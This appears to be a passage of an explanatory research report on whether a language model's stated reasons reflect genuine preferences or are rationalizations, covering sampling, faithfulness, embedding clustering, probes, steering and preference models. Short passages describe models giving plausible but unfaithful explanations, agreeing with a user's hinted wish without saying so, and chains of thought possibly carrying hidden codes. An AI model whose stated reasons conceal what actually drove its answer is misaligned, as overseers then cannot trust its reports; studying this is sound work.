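# Do a language model's reasons show real preferences, or are they made up to fit its answer?

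## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often ask these models questions about ethics, taste or policy that have no agreed answer, and the models usually reply with a verdict and reasons. If someone asks the same question in a new conversation, the verdict may change, and the reasons change with it. Researchers disagree about what those reasons reveal. They might reflect something in the model that favours one option over another, or the model might produce fluent reasons for whatever answer it gave.

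This report uses one invented example throughout. A user asks a model 100 times, in the same words, whether to tell a friend a painful truth. Each run is a new conversation, so no run can affect another. The model answers "tell" and cites honesty in 60 runs, and answers "keep quiet" and cites kindness in the other 40.

Does the model have real but conflicting leanings towards honesty and kindness? Or did something unrelated to either value determine the answer, and did the model write reasons to fit it? The close fit between reasons and answers can't settle this, because we would expect it under every serious account of what happens inside the model. To make progress, we need to know something about how a model produces text and use the words "faithful" and "preference" carefully.

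### How one question gets two answers

A language model writes one token at a time, as *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next set of scores. Each token therefore depends on the user's prompt and on everything the model has already written.

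There are several ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling, which is the usual method, draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, much as a loaded die would. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how loaded the die is: the software divides every score by τ before applying softmax, so that token i comes up with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

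where uᵢ is its score. Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified case with a vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". The scores never change; only the temperature does.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .95 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| 1 | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
| 10 | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 |
| 100 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 |

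The same arithmetic applies to the painful-truth example. Suppose the model must begin with its verdict, and at temperature 1 the odds are three to two for "tell". Changing the temperature to τ raises those odds to the power 1/τ. At 0.5, about 69 runs in 100 would come out as "tell", at 0.1 about 98, and at 2 only 55. So the 60/40 split depends on both the model and the chosen temperature. It also comes from a sample, and 60 out of 100 is compatible with an underlying probability anywhere from about 50 to about 69 per cent.

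All 100 runs start from the same prompt and the same fixed model, so (rounding errors aside) they start from the same internal state. Any difference between run 12 and run 13 comes from the random draw that follows. This doesn't prove that the split is just noise, because something in the model set the odds of the draw at three to two.

Output often still varies when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software then always takes the top token. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests from many users into batches. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The size of a batch changes the order of additions, which shifts the tokens' scores very slightly.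 When two tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one comes top, and all the later text follows from that token. The advice a user gets about a friend could therefore depend, in a small way, on how busy the server was.

Rewording the question, or listing "keep quiet" before "tell", is a different matter. That changes the prompt, and with it the scores themselves.

### Reasons after the answer, and reasons before it

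Since every token depends on the ones before it, the order of verdict and reasons matters a good deal. In the answer-first format the model writes its choice and then its reasons. In the reason-first format it writes the reasons and then the choice. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, use the older names predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. Reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer also goes by the name chain of thought, and is the main case of reason-first writing. In symbols, the two formats draw their text in this order:

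- answer-first: P(answer | question), then P(reasons | question, answer)
- reason-first: P(reasons | question), then P(answer | question, reasons)

The bar means "given". In an answer-first run about the friend, the draw that matters is the one that produces "tell". The model then writes its remarks on honesty with "tell" as part of its input, along with the user's question. In a reason-first run, the important draw may come well before the verdict, perhaps where the first sentence could turn either to trust or to hurt feelings. By the time the model reaches its verdict, several sentences about trust may have made "keep quiet" very unlikely. The overall 60 per cent is then an average over all the reasoning texts the model might have written, each weighted by its probability.

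Even so, reasons that come before an answer don't necessarily influence it. The prompt alone may have made "tell" so likely that the model would have given the same answer after a paragraph of nonsense. Many current models also write a long chain of thought that the user never sees, so even when a reply gives the answer first, the model may have already written its reasons.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

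An explanation can be convincing without being true of the thing it explains. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines faithfulness in more causal terms: a faithful explanation reflects the factors that produced the output. This definition is more useful for the friend's case because it leaves open what sort of factor might be at work. If the model answered "tell" because that option came first in the list, but gave a paragraph on honesty as its reason, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

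Agarwal and colleagues argue that we should expect models' explanations to be plausible by default. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people give the usual reasons for the usual choices. Developers then train them further on human ratings, and raters can reward an explanation for being coherent but cannot check it against the model's computation. Neither stage directly trains models to give faithful explanations.

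The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one sometimes hardly matters. Siegel and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the two may be the same text when a problem has one natural route to its solution and the model is competent enough to take it. The model would then describe its reasoning correctly just by writing what a sensible person would write. In the friend's dilemma, however, two reasonable lines of argument lead to opposite verdicts, and a fluent writer could produce either, so a plausible explanation may not be a faithful one.

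*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, separates explanatory from causal faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the text reflects the process that led to the decision. Causal faithfulness is whether the answer would have been different if the reasoning text had been different. Only reasons written before the answer can be causally faithful, because text can't affect what was written before it, so a model's remarks on honesty after it has written "tell" had no part in producing that word.

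When a model gives its answer first, the reasons that follow can't have produced that answer, but they may still describe what did. If some internal weighting of honesty raised the score for "tell", an explanation that names honesty is right about the process, even though it came too late to affect the answer.

The opposite combination is also possible. Siegel and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that an answer can depend on a chain of thought whose words do not have their ordinary meaning, either because the model's use of language has drifted or because training happened to reward a hidden code. Removing the sentences about trust would then change the verdict, but a human who read them as being about trust would misunderstand the reasoning. The two properties therefore need separate tests, and "causal faithfulness" below means only that the answer depends on the chain of thought.

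### What would count as a preference

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices alone. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to language models and treats a revealed preference as a disposition "to choose one thing over another". It contrasts this with stated preference, where a model only says what it would choose and faces no consequences. In its experiments, the models carry out the tasks they pick. By that standard, the friend example shows only stated preferences, since the model never has to break bad news to anyone.

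Both kinds of evidence can support an as-if preference: a ranking that predicts the model's choices, with no claim about what happens inside it. Such a ranking comes cheaply. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the softmax rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, the random utility model, in which a chooser gives each option i a value

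Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

and takes the option with the highest total. Here uᵢ is the token's score, which plays the part of a stable utility, and εᵢ is a random shock drawn from a particular bell-like, lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. At temperature 1, a gap of about 0.41 between the scores for "tell" and "keep quiet" gives exactly the 60/40 odds.

The proof works for any scores, including scores that result entirely from a quirk of phrasing. Buchanan and Foster say this clearly, and treat whether the scores behave like a stable preference as a further question. To answer it, they borrow conditions from economics. For instance, rankings should not be circular, and adding an irrelevant third option should not change the relative odds of the first two. If the model chooses "keep quiet" whenever it is listed first and rejects it whenever it is listed second, the model is at best ranking positions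 in the list.

A model could meet all these conditions and we still wouldn't know what happens inside it. Having an internal preference is a stronger condition. It requires a state inside the model that represents one option as better and causes the model to choose it. Both parts are necessary. A habit of picking the first-listed option causes choices but doesn't represent any option as better. A model might also represent honesty as the thing most people approve of, but never use that representation when it gives advice.

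Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, use a closely related idea, which they call an evaluative representation. It encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, as opposed to a descriptive property. For example, a model can represent an ice cream as good or as cold, but only "good" is an evaluation. A candidate representation should predict what the model chooses across many tasks, it should shift when the model's evaluation of a given task shifts, and interfering with it should change the choice. Context matters because a model playing a villain may favour different things from the same model playing a helpful assistant.

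In this report, "genuine preference" means an internal preference, as opposed to a ranking that merely fits the model's behaviour from outside. Calling a preference genuine doesn't imply that the model is conscious or cares how things turn out. For example, we can say that a chess program evaluates positions and that these evaluations cause its moves without taking a view on whether it enjoys winning.

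### Four readings of the split

On the competing-preferences reading, the model has two or more real tendencies, here towards honesty and towards kindness, which conflict and shape both its verdict and its reasons. On the confusion reading, the split comes from noise, wording or option order, not from anything the model favours. On the rationalization reading, the model first reaches its answer, by whatever means, and then writes reasons to fit it. On the construction reading, the model has no settled preference beforehand, and writing the reasons produces its choice.

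These four accounts can overlap. Competing preferences and confusion are rival explanations of the split, while rationalization explains where the reasons come from and can be combined with either. The model might pick "tell" because of noise and then justify it. It might also pick "tell" because of a real leaning towards honesty, and still compose the justification afterwards from stock phrases about friendship. Evidence that the reasons were composed after the verdict therefore leaves open whether a preference led to it.

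### Looking inside the model, and comparing texts

As a model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier, or sometimes a simple formula for predicting a score, that researchers train to read one piece of information off them. Gilg and colleagues use the linear kind, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

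μ̂ = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and μ̂ the probe's estimate of how strongly the model favours a task. The researchers fit w on some tasks and then check the estimates on others.

In the friend's dilemma, all 100 runs share the same activations at the end of the question, so a probe placed there could at most estimate the odds of "tell", not predict which runs would end in it. To learn more, researchers have to compare different questions or read the activations later, once the runs have begun to diverge.

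A probe may also predict a model's choices just by detecting the topic. If a model tends to choose mathematics over insults, for example, such a probe will do quite well. To check for this, researchers can train a second probe on the output of a separate program that encodes only the content of the text, and see whether it predicts the choices as well as the first.

Steering tests for cause by adding a vector, a list of numbers such as w, to a model's activations while it runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can vary the vector's strength, reverse its sign, and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same size. If adding an alleged "honesty" direction changed the model's choice from "keep quiet" to "tell", and random vectors had no effect, that would be evidence that the direction helps cause the choice. A probe alone cannot provide this evidence, because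 a model can contain information without using it.

An embedding is also a list of numbers, but it represents a piece of text and is used to compare that text with others. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, and researchers usually measure closeness by the angle between two embeddings. Two of the model's explanations about what friends owe each other would probably be closer to each other than to one about sparing someone's feelings. Researchers can therefore measure similarity across hundreds of explanations without reading them all. But an embedding depends only on the finished words, so two identical explanations get identical embeddings even if the model produced them in quite different ways.

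## What it shows that reasons cluster by answer

In the invented example, every "tell" is justified by honesty and every "keep quiet" by kindness. Real explanations are less neatly divided. A model may answer "tell" but spend most of its reply on how to do it gently, or answer "keep quiet" but concede that friends deserve the truth. Researchers therefore need to measure how strongly reasons cluster by answer, meaning how much more the explanations for one answer resemble each other than they resemble explanations for a different answer.

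### Measuring the clustering

The usual method is to compute an embedding for each explanation and then the similarity of every pair. Cosine similarity, the standard measure, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as the texts have less in common. Suppose five runs of the friend question give three explanations for "tell" (T1, T2, T3) and two for "keep quiet" (K1, K2), and that T3 is mostly about sparing the friend's feelings. The similarities might look like this:

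| | T1 | T2 | T3 | K1 | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| K1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| K2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average similarity is 0.70 for the four pairs that share an answer and 0.50 for the six that don't, so by this measure the explanations cluster by answer.

A silhouette score makes the same comparison for each explanation separately. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sets out the standard formula. Take distance to be 1 minus similarity. For each explanation, a is its average distance to the others with the same answer, and b is its average distance to the explanations for the other answer (or the nearest other answer, if there are several). Then

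s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the explanation is closer to its own group.

| Explanation | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| K1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| K2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.39. T3 scores below zero because it reads more like the case for keeping quiet.

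Whether 0.39 is high depends on what chance would give. Five explanations can be divided into a group of three and a group of two in only ten ways, and one of these, which puts T3 with K1 and K2, scores 0.53. Two of the ten divisions, including the real one, therefore score at least 0.39, so five explanations are far too few to rule out chance. With 100 explanations, a researcher can shuffle the answers among them many times and count how often a shuffled version scores as high as the real one. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) uses this check on clusters of mathematical solutions, with 200 random divisions that keep the original group sizes. Because the sizes stay the same, an uneven split, such as 60 to 40, can't explain the score by itself.

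People who name the clusters' themes need a check of this kind too, because a reader can find a theme in almost any pile of essays. The same study asked language models to name the approach that the solutions in each cluster shared, and also gave them arbitrary collections as a control. The standard, set in advance, was that the models had to find a coherent approach in at least 60 per cent of the real clusters and at most 20 per cent of the controls.

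A high score can also occur because every explanation repeats its verdict ("so you should tell your friend"). The embeddings will then partly group by answer even when the other sentences are interchangeable, so researchers should remove the verdict before comparing the texts. Texts also group by features other than the answer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) applies silhouette scores to reasoning text labeled by the company behind each model, and its plots show models grouping by company.

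Embeddings can also miss differences. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the reasoning that models write for the same question in different languages, and finds that overall similarity can stay high while the individual steps and their order differ. The same thing happens between two English texts, so a low silhouette score for the friend question would not prove that the model reasons the same way whichever answer it gives.

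### What researchers have measured so far

No solid published study measures whether reasons cluster by answer when a model is given the same prompt about a value question many times and its verdicts split. In the closest test, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models factual questions along with a document that contradicted the true answer. In one version of the prompt, the model had answered before it saw the document. In the other, it saw the document at once and was told to rely on its own knowledge. The two versions produced opposite answers in 71 cases, about a fifth of the total.

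Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and compared the reasoning texts. The average similarity was 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer, 0.784 for pairs that reached opposite answers, and 0.140 for random pairs from different questions. So the reasons clustered by answer, but very weakly, and nearly all the resemblance came from the topic. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts about Tsutomu Seki (Japanese astronomer, comet discoverer, guitar teacher) but reached opposite conclusions about whether he was a politician.

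This is weak evidence in either direction. The opposite answers came from different prompts, and the comparison is between questions where the answer changed and other questions where it stayed the same. Only GPT-4o showed a reliable gap on its own, 0.132, based on 12 changed answers. These numbers don't show whether the type of question matters, but reasons might well cluster more for a question about friendship than for one about an astronomer's job, because honesty and kindness are different arguments, while the same facts about a job can support either answer.

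Three other papers bear on the question indirectly. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) samples many replies, clusters their embeddings and picks a reply from the largest cluster. On problems with one fixed answer, the method closely tracks a plain majority vote, which suggests that texts with the same answer tend to have similar embeddings. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, clustered 1,976 explanations that models gave for their answers to psychological questionnaires. But each explanation covered a whole questionnaire, and the clusters reflect content rather than any single choice. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted several rankings to models' repeated choices but left comparing those rankings with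 reasoning texts to future work.

A model can also give different reasons for the same answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked models about 100 moral scenarios, three times each, and had them give a verdict and then name the ethical framework behind it. Depending on the model and its settings, the verdict varied across the three runs on 0 to 7 scenarios, and the named framework varied on 4 to 22. If the same is true of the friend question, some of the variation in reasons will be unrelated to whether the model answers "tell" or "keep quiet".

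### Four ways to get the same match

Suppose that a careful study did find strong clustering in the friend's case. At least four causal structures could have produced it:

- preference → answer, and preference → reasons
- noise → answer → reasons
- some other cause → answer → reasons
- reasons → answer

On the competing-preferences reading, answers and reasons match because the same preference produces both. A leaning towards honesty makes the model more likely to answer "tell" and also makes it write about honesty. A leaning towards kindness does the same for "keep quiet" and reasons about kindness.

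On the confusion reading, an accident of sampling or phrasing determines whether the model answers "tell" or "keep quiet". The model then gives the usual reasons for that advice, which are about honesty for "tell" and kindness for "keep quiet".

The rationalization reading differs only in what starts the process. Perhaps the user's wording hints that they would like to speak up, and the model answers "tell" because it tends to agree with users. It then writes about honesty without mentioning the hint. On the construction reading, the reasons lead to the answer, as when a few sentences about trust make "tell" the natural conclusion.

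A researcher who collected 100 replies would find honesty paired with "tell" and kindness with "keep quiet" in every case. This match reveals little about where the answers came from, because reasons can fit an answer even when the model hasn't seen the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models saw the answer options but not the question, and wrote out their reasoning before choosing. GPT-5 then read that reasoning and did better than chance at predicting which option the model had chosen, but not at telling whether the choice was correct.

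*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a related distinction about human decisions. A model may predict a person's choice, or give a plausible rationale for it, without explaining what produced it, and evaluations often conflate the three. Clustering by answer shows that the model can supply a suitable rationale for each answer.

### How much the match should change anyone's mind

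Bayes' rule can measure how much clustering favors one reading over another. It multiplies the prior probability of each reading by the probability of the evidence under that reading, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose for now that competing preferences, rationalization and confusion are mutually exclusive, and that each has a prior of one third. "Rationalization" here means that something other than a preference or noise picked the answer. Suppose also that clustering has a probability of 0.95 under competing preferences, 0.95 under rationalization and 0.90 under confusion, which is slightly lower because a confused model might sometimes muddle its reasons too. These numbers are invented, but very different ones would be hard to defend.

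| Reading | Prior | Probability of clustering | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing preferences | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Rationalization | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Confusion | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The evidence barely changes the probabilities. If the study were repeated on ten independent questions and all showed clustering, the probability of confusion would fall only to about 0.23. Competing preferences and rationalization would still be equally likely, at 0.39 each, even after a thousand questions. Adding the construction reading, under which clustering also has a probability of 0.95, would only split the total probability among four explanations.

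A failure to cluster would be more informative than clustering. With the same numbers, its probability is 0.10 if the model is confused and 0.05 under each of the other two readings, so the probability of confusion would rise to 0.50 and the other two would fall to 0.25 each. That makes clustering worth checking. But someone who already thinks the model has real leanings towards honesty and kindness has no reason to become more confident if its reasons do cluster.

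### What the sampling process rules out

We can work out one thing about the causes from how a model produces text. In the answer-first format, with the same prompt every time and no hidden reasoning, the reply must open with the verdict. As the previous section explained, all 100 runs then share the same internal state at the end of the question, apart from numerical noise. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, checked this on the server they used for most of their experiments and found that identical prompts returned identical next-token probabilities.

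If the model leans towards honesty by the end of the question, it does so in every run, including the 40 "keep quiet" runs, so that leaning cannot explain why the runs differ. The runs first differ when the software samples the verdict, and the reasons then differ because the model is continuing different texts. In this format, the sampled answer therefore causes the difference in reasons, whichever reading is correct.

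Suppose instead that the reasons depended only on the model's state before it sampled an answer, so that honesty came up in 60 per cent of runs whatever the answer was. On average, honesty would then accompany "tell" in 36 runs out of 100 and kindness would accompany "keep quiet" in 16, so the reason would match the answer in only 52. The gap between 52 and 100 comes from the model reading its own answer.

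The leanings towards honesty and kindness must therefore be present together in a single state before the language model gives its verdict. This rules out the possibility that honesty wins inside the model on some runs and kindness on others before a word appears. Taken literally, the mixture model that Chawla and colleagues use works in that way, since it first draws one of several rankings for each comparison and then chooses by that ranking. They present it only as a description of behaviour, and it can only be that in the friend's case, because no ranking is drawn inside the language model before the verdict is drawn.

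A modified version of the competing-preferences reading is still possible. The two leanings might jointly set the odds at three to two, and once the model has written its verdict, the matching leaning might help shape the explanation. The confusion reading is also still possible. On that reading, the odds come from an accident of phrasing and the reasons come from stock arguments. The two readings differ over what is in the shared state, which can't be determined by comparing finished explanations with each other.

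### When the reasons come first, or the prompt changes

When the model gives its reasons before its answer, the runs diverge while it is still writing the reasons. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) made practical use of this divergence by sampling many lines of reasoning for the same problem and taking the most common final answer.

Clustering is stronger evidence here than in the answer-first format. The draw for the verdict is independent of the earlier draws. So if the reasoning did not affect the verdict, the model would answer "tell" 60 per cent of the time whether it had written about trust or about hurt feelings, and the reasons would not cluster. If they do cluster, something in the text must have changed the odds of the verdict, which is causal faithfulness in the limited sense defined earlier.

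A very small part of the text might settle the answer. A reply that opens with "My instinct is to be honest with her" has nearly given its answer already, and the remaining sentences may be justification even though they come before the formal answer. The opening could have come from a leaning, chance or a tendency to please. Resampling can show which sentences affect the answer, and a later section describes those experiments.

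Whether a model reasons before or after deciding also affects both its reasons and its decision. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 trolley problems, in which a runaway car must hit one of two groups, and tested both orders. They scored the reasons from −1, if all appealed to duties and rules, to +1, if all appealed to consequences. Reasons written after the decision averaged 0.23, and reasons written before it averaged 0.05. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.64 when they decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first.

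Samway and colleagues also found that reasons correlated more closely with decisions when models wrote the reasons first. That would make sense if the reasons helped produce the decisions. But the correlation is across models, so it shows that models that often mention the number of lives also tend to save the larger group. It doesn't show that one model's reasons change to match when it gives different answers to the same dilemma.

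If the prompts vary, the sampling argument no longer holds. One user might describe the friend as fragile and another as someone who hates being lied to. The model's state then differs before it writes anything, and that difference could push both the verdict and the reasons in the same direction. But this common cause may only be the prompt, since a model is likely to repeat the word "fragile" if the prompt contains it. Researchers who pool reworded prompts should therefore measure clustering separately within each wording.

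### How selection can create a match

Whether a reason matches the recorded answer sometimes depends on the people or software that handled the replies. Magistrali and Shani studied groups of model agents that had to escalate or dismiss security alerts. The prompt asked each agent for an answer and then a short reason. The software recorded an action drawn at random from the model's probabilities for the two options, instead of the answer the agent wrote. An agent could therefore write a reason for escalating an alert and have "dismiss" recorded as its action.

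When the reason contradicted the recorded action, the software discarded it. If other agents were going to see the reason, it usually tried to replace it by asking the model for a new one that fitted the action. Magistrali and Shani report the rates for 144,356 decisions by the non-hostile agents:

| | Reasons visible to other agents | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 92,874 | 51,482 |
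| Reason contradicted the recorded action | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Replaced with a new reason | 11.0% | 0% |
| Left empty | 16.2% | 3.3% |

In the visible condition, that is about 25,000 contradictions, and the software replaced about 10,000 of them with new reasons written to fit the action. Someone who saw only the finished records would find that every surviving reason fitted its action, but couldn't tell that about 13 per cent of them had been written afterwards to do so. Magistrali and Shani disclose the procedure and call the replacements post hoc justifications. They weren't testing whether reasons reveal preferences, but anyone who reused their records for that question would need to know about the replacements.

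Milder filters can have a similar effect. Jeripity Venkata left out replies that matched neither answer, which on obscure facts ranged from 22 per cent of replies for one model to 51 per cent for another. This rule is sensible for a study of clear decisions, but it removes hedged replies, whose reasons may cluster least clearly by answer. In the five-explanation example, dropping T3 as too ambiguous would raise the average silhouette from 0.39 to 0.67. Reports of clustering should therefore state how many replies were discarded and give the score with and without them.

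### What to compare the clustering with

Even an unfiltered score means little without a baseline, such as the score for reasons given for an assigned answer. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) shows how to collect such reasons. Its models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to list possible explanations for every label, including labels they might never have chosen. For the friend's dilemma, a researcher could ask for 60 defences of "tell" and 40 of "keep quiet" and compute the silhouette score again. If the assigned reasons cluster as tightly as the spontaneous ones, clustering doesn't require the model to favour anything.

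The way a researcher assigns the answer can affect the reasons. An instruction such as "argue for keeping quiet" changes the prompt, and the model may write differently because it has been told to make a case. The researcher can instead insert "keep quiet" as the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. In an answer-first run, the model would then have exactly the same text in front of it as if it had generated those words itself, so it would produce the same range of reasons with the same probabilities. A clustering study could therefore never distinguish the reasons that follow an inserted answer from those that follow an answer the model generated.

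The model's reasons can also be compared with reasons written by another model or by people. If a second model's defences of "tell" are close to the first model's, the clusters probably reflect the arguments that the question makes available. Research on essay marking provides some evidence of this. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that models whose scores agreed more with a human marker's also tended to write rationales closer in meaning to the human's.

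Style complicates the comparison. *EVADE* (2025), which compares explanations written by people and by models for the same kind of sentence task, found that a model's explanations were generally more similar in meaning to each other than people's were, and that explanations by a model and a person were the least similar. Comparing two writers' reasons directly would therefore mostly reflect who wrote them. A better comparison is whether "tell" reasons differ from "keep quiet" reasons in the same way for both writers. If the first model, when giving reasons for "tell", often mentioned something that the second model rarely did, such as the risk that the friend finds out later, that would be worth testing.

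### What each reading predicts

Distinguishing between the readings requires tests whose results would be likely under some and unlikely under others. The table lists what each reading predicts for the tests in the rest of the report. As in the Bayesian example, the rationalization column assumes that something other than a preference or noise determined the answer.

| Test | Competing preferences | Confusion | Rationalization | Construction |
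|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question or swap the options | The odds stay roughly the same | The odds move with wording or order | The odds move only if the change affects the hidden cause | The odds move if the change alters how the reasons begin |
| Probe the model before it writes reasons | A signal of which option is better predicts the odds across many questions, beyond what topic explains | No such signal; at most, traces of wording or position | The coming answer is readable, without a matching signal of value | The answer becomes readable only as the reasons develop |
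| Steer along a supposed value direction | The choice shifts, and random vectors do much less | No more effect than random vectors | Little effect on the choice unless the direction carries the hidden cause | The choice shifts mainly because the reasons do |
| Replace or resample the reasons before the answer | The odds shift partly, and the leanings still pull | The answer changes erratically, even after irrelevant edits | The answer mostly stays the same | The answer follows the new reasons |
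| Assign the answer and ask for reasons | Reasons for options the model disfavours differ from its usual ones | No difference from its usual reasons | No difference from its usual reasons | Equally good reasons, and later choices in the same conversation may follow them |
| Compare stated with measured drivers of choice | The values it names are the ones that move its choices | Order and wording move its choices, and it doesn't name them | A cause it doesn't name moves its choices | The match is good for reasons written first and poor for reasons written afterwards |
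| Look for the same preference in other behaviour | The same leanings appear in tasks and costly choices | Little carries over | The hidden cause may carry over, but the stated values don't | Carries over only where the model writes similar reasons |

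## The case that competing preferences produce both choice and reasons

Chawla and colleagues argue that a language model picks up a population of perspectives, which they call a "parliament of thoughts", from two stages of training. The model first learns to predict text by millions of people, who often disagree about values. It then learns from the ratings of many annotators, who may judge the same pair of replies by different standards. On this view, each answer is something like the result of a vote. The 60/40 split over the friend's painful truth would mean that an honesty-minded outlook carries more weight in the model than a kindness-minded one, but not enough to win every time.

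Training a model to predict text rewards it for preserving the differences between these authors rather than averaging them. If 60 per cent of advice writers would say "tell" and 40 per cent "keep quiet", a model predicts best by giving the two answers those probabilities. It also predicts better if it learns which opinions go together. A writer who advises telling the friend will probably go on to mention trust, and may also disapprove of white lies at work. A model that has learned these connections could draw its verdict and its reasons from the same source, as the competing-preferences reading requires.

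The model could also learn them only as facts about how people write, without favouring anything itself. The argument from training therefore makes the reading plausible, but the evidence has to come from models' choices and activations.

### One ranking with noise

The best-known evidence that language models have orderly preferences suggests a single ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by showing each model two outcomes at a time and asking which it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as a reply. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, with the outcomes in both orders so that a habit of picking one letter would cancel out.

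They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread s(x). To choose between two outcomes, this model draws a value for each from a bell curve and takes the higher one, so that

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²) )

The function Φ turns a gap, measured in units of the combined spread, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 0.25 gives about 0.6, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.98. In the friend's case, the averages for "tell" and "keep quiet" would differ by only a quarter of their combined spread.

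Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of values fitted to a language model's choices predicted those choices better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes could also estimate the values from a model's activations as it read a single outcome, and in larger models these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted values did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems and do more than repeat biases from their training data.

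This is good evidence against the idea that models' choices are entirely arbitrary, because accidents of phrasing wouldn't put hundreds of outcomes in a consistent order. But it doesn't show that a model has competing preferences, because in the fitted model a split between two outcomes only means that they lie close together on a single scale.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) write about people rather than language models, and distinguish conflict from indifference. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or 1,000 other people is conflicted, because they have powerful priorities on both sides. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent, because they have no such priorities. Either person may answer inconsistently if an interviewer insists on a choice. Flanigan and Si prove that the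 standard models, which give each option one score, are a special case of their own model in which all indecision becomes noise. A 60/40 split on the friend's question could therefore mean that honesty and kindness both strongly influence the language model, or that neither influences it much.

### When one ranking is not enough

Splits on several related questions reveal more than a split on one. Suppose the user could also drop a hint. In 60 per cent of its choices, the model follows an honesty-minded outlook, preferring telling to hinting and hinting to keeping quiet. In the other 40 per cent, it follows a kindness-minded outlook, preferring hinting to keeping quiet and keeping quiet to telling.

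| Comparison | Honesty picks | Kindness picks | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell or hint | tell | hint | tell wins 0.6 |
| Hint or keep quiet | hint | hint | hint wins 1.0 |
| Tell or keep quiet | tell | keep quiet | tell wins 0.6 |

No single ranking with equal noise on every option can produce these results. "Tell" would have to be slightly above "hint", and "hint" far above "keep quiet". "Tell" would then be even further above "keep quiet" and should beat it almost every time, yet it wins only 60 per cent of the time. The results break a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then

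P(i over k) ≥ max( P(i over j), P(j over k) )

Here the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 1.0, a shortfall of 0.4.

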